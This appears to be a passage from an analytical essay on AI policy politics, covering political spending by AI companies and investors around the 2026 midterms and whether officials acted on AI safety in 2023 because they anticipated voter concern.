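Companies and their investors were willing to spend money on AI policy regardless of what voters thought. Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend without limit, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That November its leaders named their first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Advertisements against him attacked his former job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. Their funders evidently thought immigration would sway more voters than AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supported candidates in favour of AI safeguards. This spending gave politicians an electoral reason to care about AI rules,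 but it came from donors, some of whom supported such rules while others opposed them.

### Did officials expect voters to care?

Officials may have acted in 2023 because they expected AI to become a voting issue and wanted a record to defend when it did. Polls gave them some reason to expect this, since majorities agreed that AI could endanger humanity and that the government should regulate it. If so, officials were responding to what V. O. Key called latent opinion. Their expectation would now look far-sighted, because AI was prominent in the 2026 campaign, at least in the form of data centres.

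The best evidence against the view that governments acted in 2023 because they anticipated public concern comes from senior congressional staff, whose job is to anticipate voters. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), pollsters asked them in spring 2026 which issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms, allowing three answers. Ninety-three percent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent named AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. If so few expected AI to matter to voters in an election about six months away, probably few expected it to in 2023. However, the staff did not write Biden's order or organise the Bletchley summit, and they were predicting one election, whereas a president might take precautions against an accident at any time.

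The type of measure also matters, because an official who expects voters to become angry about something gains most from a policy they will notice. The public hardly notices tests of models for dangerous abilities or reports to a government department, and Sunak told people not to worry about the danger his summit addressed. Expected public anger is a much better explanation for state laws against faked election videos and for politicians' reluctance in 2026 to be seen supporting a data centre. It is more likely that experts and companies persuaded a few leaders to act on catastrophic risk while voters were mostly thinking about prices.
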